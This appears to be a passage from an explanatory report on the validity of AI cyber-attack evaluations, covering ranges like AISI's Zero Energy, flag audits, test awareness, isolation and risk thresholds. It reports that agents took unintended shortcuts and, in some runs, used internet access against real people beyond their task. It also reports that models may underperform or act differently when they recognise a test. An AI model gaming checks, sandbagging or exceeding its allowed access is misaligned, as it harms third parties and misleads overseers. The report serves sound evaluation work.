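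Real attackers can also use outside resources. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models could not look up documentation or download tools. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might recognise a dead end that an agent would spend hours on.

An attacker can also choose among targets. Suppose an agent could break into 1% of companies. If someone tried it on 100 companies, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the 100 attempts would cost about $17,000.

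For reasons like these, AISI describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. This is a reasonable claim about what the models can do with more resources. But their success rate against real companies could be lower than in the test, because the lack of a security team and the unintended starting position both made the test easier.

### Unintended solutions

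An agent's success may still be valid if it reaches the goal in a way the designer did not expect. An agent that finds an unplanned permission error on the example network's application server has done what a real attacker would do. But if it reads the record from the verifier's own files, the result is not evidence about real companies, which have no verifier. The router error in Zero Energy is harder to classify. Real routers have errors too, but this one let the agent skip a stage of the attack that AISI wanted to test.

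To find out how common such cases are, an evaluator has to look at how each agent got its answer. Milner, Shao and colleagues (*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, 2026) did this for 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag puzzles. Language-model judges used the record of each attempt to work out where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had exploited the target before then. Human experts checked a sample of 92 and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine.

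Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a demonstrated exploit. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking considerably (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60). This rule may be slightly too strict, because in 115 cases a model worked out the flag by reasoning, which can be a legitimate way to solve a puzzle.

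Reviewers found only nine flags that a model had recalled from training. But a model could also have memorised the method from a published solution and carried it out, and the audit would count that as a genuine solve.

Web access can have a larger effect. In another experiment that Milner and colleagues cite, it raised an agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags came from public solutions.

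Milner and colleagues tried a quicker check, searching for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag, but it marked 28% of genuine solutions and 29% of unsupported ones as suspicious. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, so someone has to read what came before it.

Shortcuts are easier to detect in ranges than in puzzles, because a verifier can log each compromise. On the example network, the record should not appear in the agent's transcript before the verifier has logged the agent's takeover of the application server. If it does, the evaluator can look for the shortcut and decide whether a real company might have it too. If not, the evaluator can close it and repeat the run.

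### Recognising the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. It might refuse, or try less hard in order to appear less dangerous, which would make the score too low. It might also try harder or take more risks than it would on a real network, because it assumes that a solution exists and that nobody will get hurt, and this could make the score too high.

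*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two reasons a model may recognize that it is being tested, the task itself and an unrealistic environment. A designer can make the environment more realistic by replacing a host name like "target-1" with one that a company would use. The task is harder to disguise, because few legitimate users would ask a model to take over a company's network, and those who would are mostly professional testers.

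The simplest check is to ask the model whether it is in a test. But as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working, because the question itself may have prompted the thought. Searching the transcript for remarks about being tested can miss cases, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The study therefore uses a model that gives a visible sign, a certain kind of annotation in its code, so that researchers can label individual responses. This helps research on detection methods, but evaluators can't count on ordinary models to give such a sign.

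The same paper cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test shifted its safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the shift depended on the model, so an evaluator can't correct every score by a fixed amount. These experiments were not about hacking, and there seems to be no good measurement of the effect on range scores. An evaluator could measure it by using a generator to build the same attack path twice, once with realistic names and documents and once with obvious signs of a test, and comparing the success rates.

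### Isolation and reset

If a range has an open route to the internet, an agent can look up a solution, download a tool or ask another model for help, and its score then reflects that help as well as its own ability. The score is also harder to reproduce, because the web may have changed by the time the next model is tested.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation to match the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and used this access to take action against real people. AISI has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time. Agents in misconfigured evaluations elsewhere also reached real organisations in 2026.

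An evaluator who wants to include outside knowledge could put a fixed copy of manuals and public tools inside the range. This gives every model the same material, though it leaves out services that an attacker could rent. Before each run, a program should also try to connect from every host to an outside address and confirm that each attempt fails. The agent's machine needs the same check, since it is often connected to the model's provider.

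A valid comparison of models also requires a complete reset between runs, because any progress left over from one model gives the next an unfair advantage. Sperisen and colleagues report that one model in the RAND tests saved time and money by building on another model's progress. They treat this as a warning about real networks, where a company may not have fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

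On the example network, the first agent might leave an administrator's account on the application server. The next agent that found it could skip the escalation, and its score would partly reflect the first agent's work. Repeated attempts by one model have the same problem. The evaluator should rebuild every host from a saved copy, including the agent's own machine, because deleting known files may miss changes nobody thought to check. The evaluator should also set new passwords so that any the agent noted earlier no longer work.

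### What risk decisions can use

Developers' safety frameworks often define thresholds in terms of real organisations. One threshold in Meta's framework is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", such as one with all patches installed and two-factor authentication. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies this framework to a coding model, acknowledges that its tests don't measure performance in a full corporate environment. It rates the risk as moderate because the model did no better than other open models. This reasoning concerns how much the model adds to what attackers already have, and it would not help to assess a model that is ahead of all the others.

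Zero Energy is closer to such a threshold, but it still falls short because it is small and has no security team. Developers can still act on a result that does not prove a model has crossed the threshold. AISI thinks the models' original research on Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating of both as critical cyber risks, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom "Zero Energy"*, a Romanian news report.

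| Range result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completes an undefended range with planted weaknesses | Poorly maintained networks are at risk once an attacker has access | Patched or monitored networks |
| Completes a hardened range without a planted path | Patching known weaknesses may not be enough | Initial access; evading a security team |
| Fails with a large budget and good tools | This version probably can't do it reliably in this setup | Other scaffolds, human help, later versions |
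| Fails with a small budget | Very little | Almost everything |

A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because one valid success shows that the agent can do the task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports a model's results on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, describes a strong score as "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world danger. A strong score may not even be necessary, since ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the Cybench puzzles and still outscored five of the ten professionals on the university network. A developer who released a model without safeguards because of a mediocre puzzle score could be making a serious mistake.

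The decision also depends on who can use the model and how. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, the protected version of Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker's chance of getting a Zero Energy result can't be read from the remaining 8.5%, because a long attack involves many requests and someone who finds a method that works can reuse it. A developer needs to test the whole attack separately with safeguards on.

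The result without safeguards matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that these models are four to six months behind the frontier, and expects them to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Governments and companies can therefore use a frontier result as an early warning, even if few people have access to the model. The NCSC advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, and to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. These precautions make sense even if the models are less effective outside the range, since they also help against human attackers.

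Others need to know how the test worked before they can rely on such a decision. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends that evaluators make the design, scoring and difficulty clear, and ideally open to inspection. But publishing a range in full would let future models learn its solution. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the generator and old instances while keeping the current seeds private, or by letting outside experts inspect the range in confidence.

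Decisions that rest on a model's failure should also be revisited as models improve. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed the range in three of ten attempts. A developer who relies on a failed run should repeat the test whenever the model or its scaffold improves substantially, even if the product keeps the same name.
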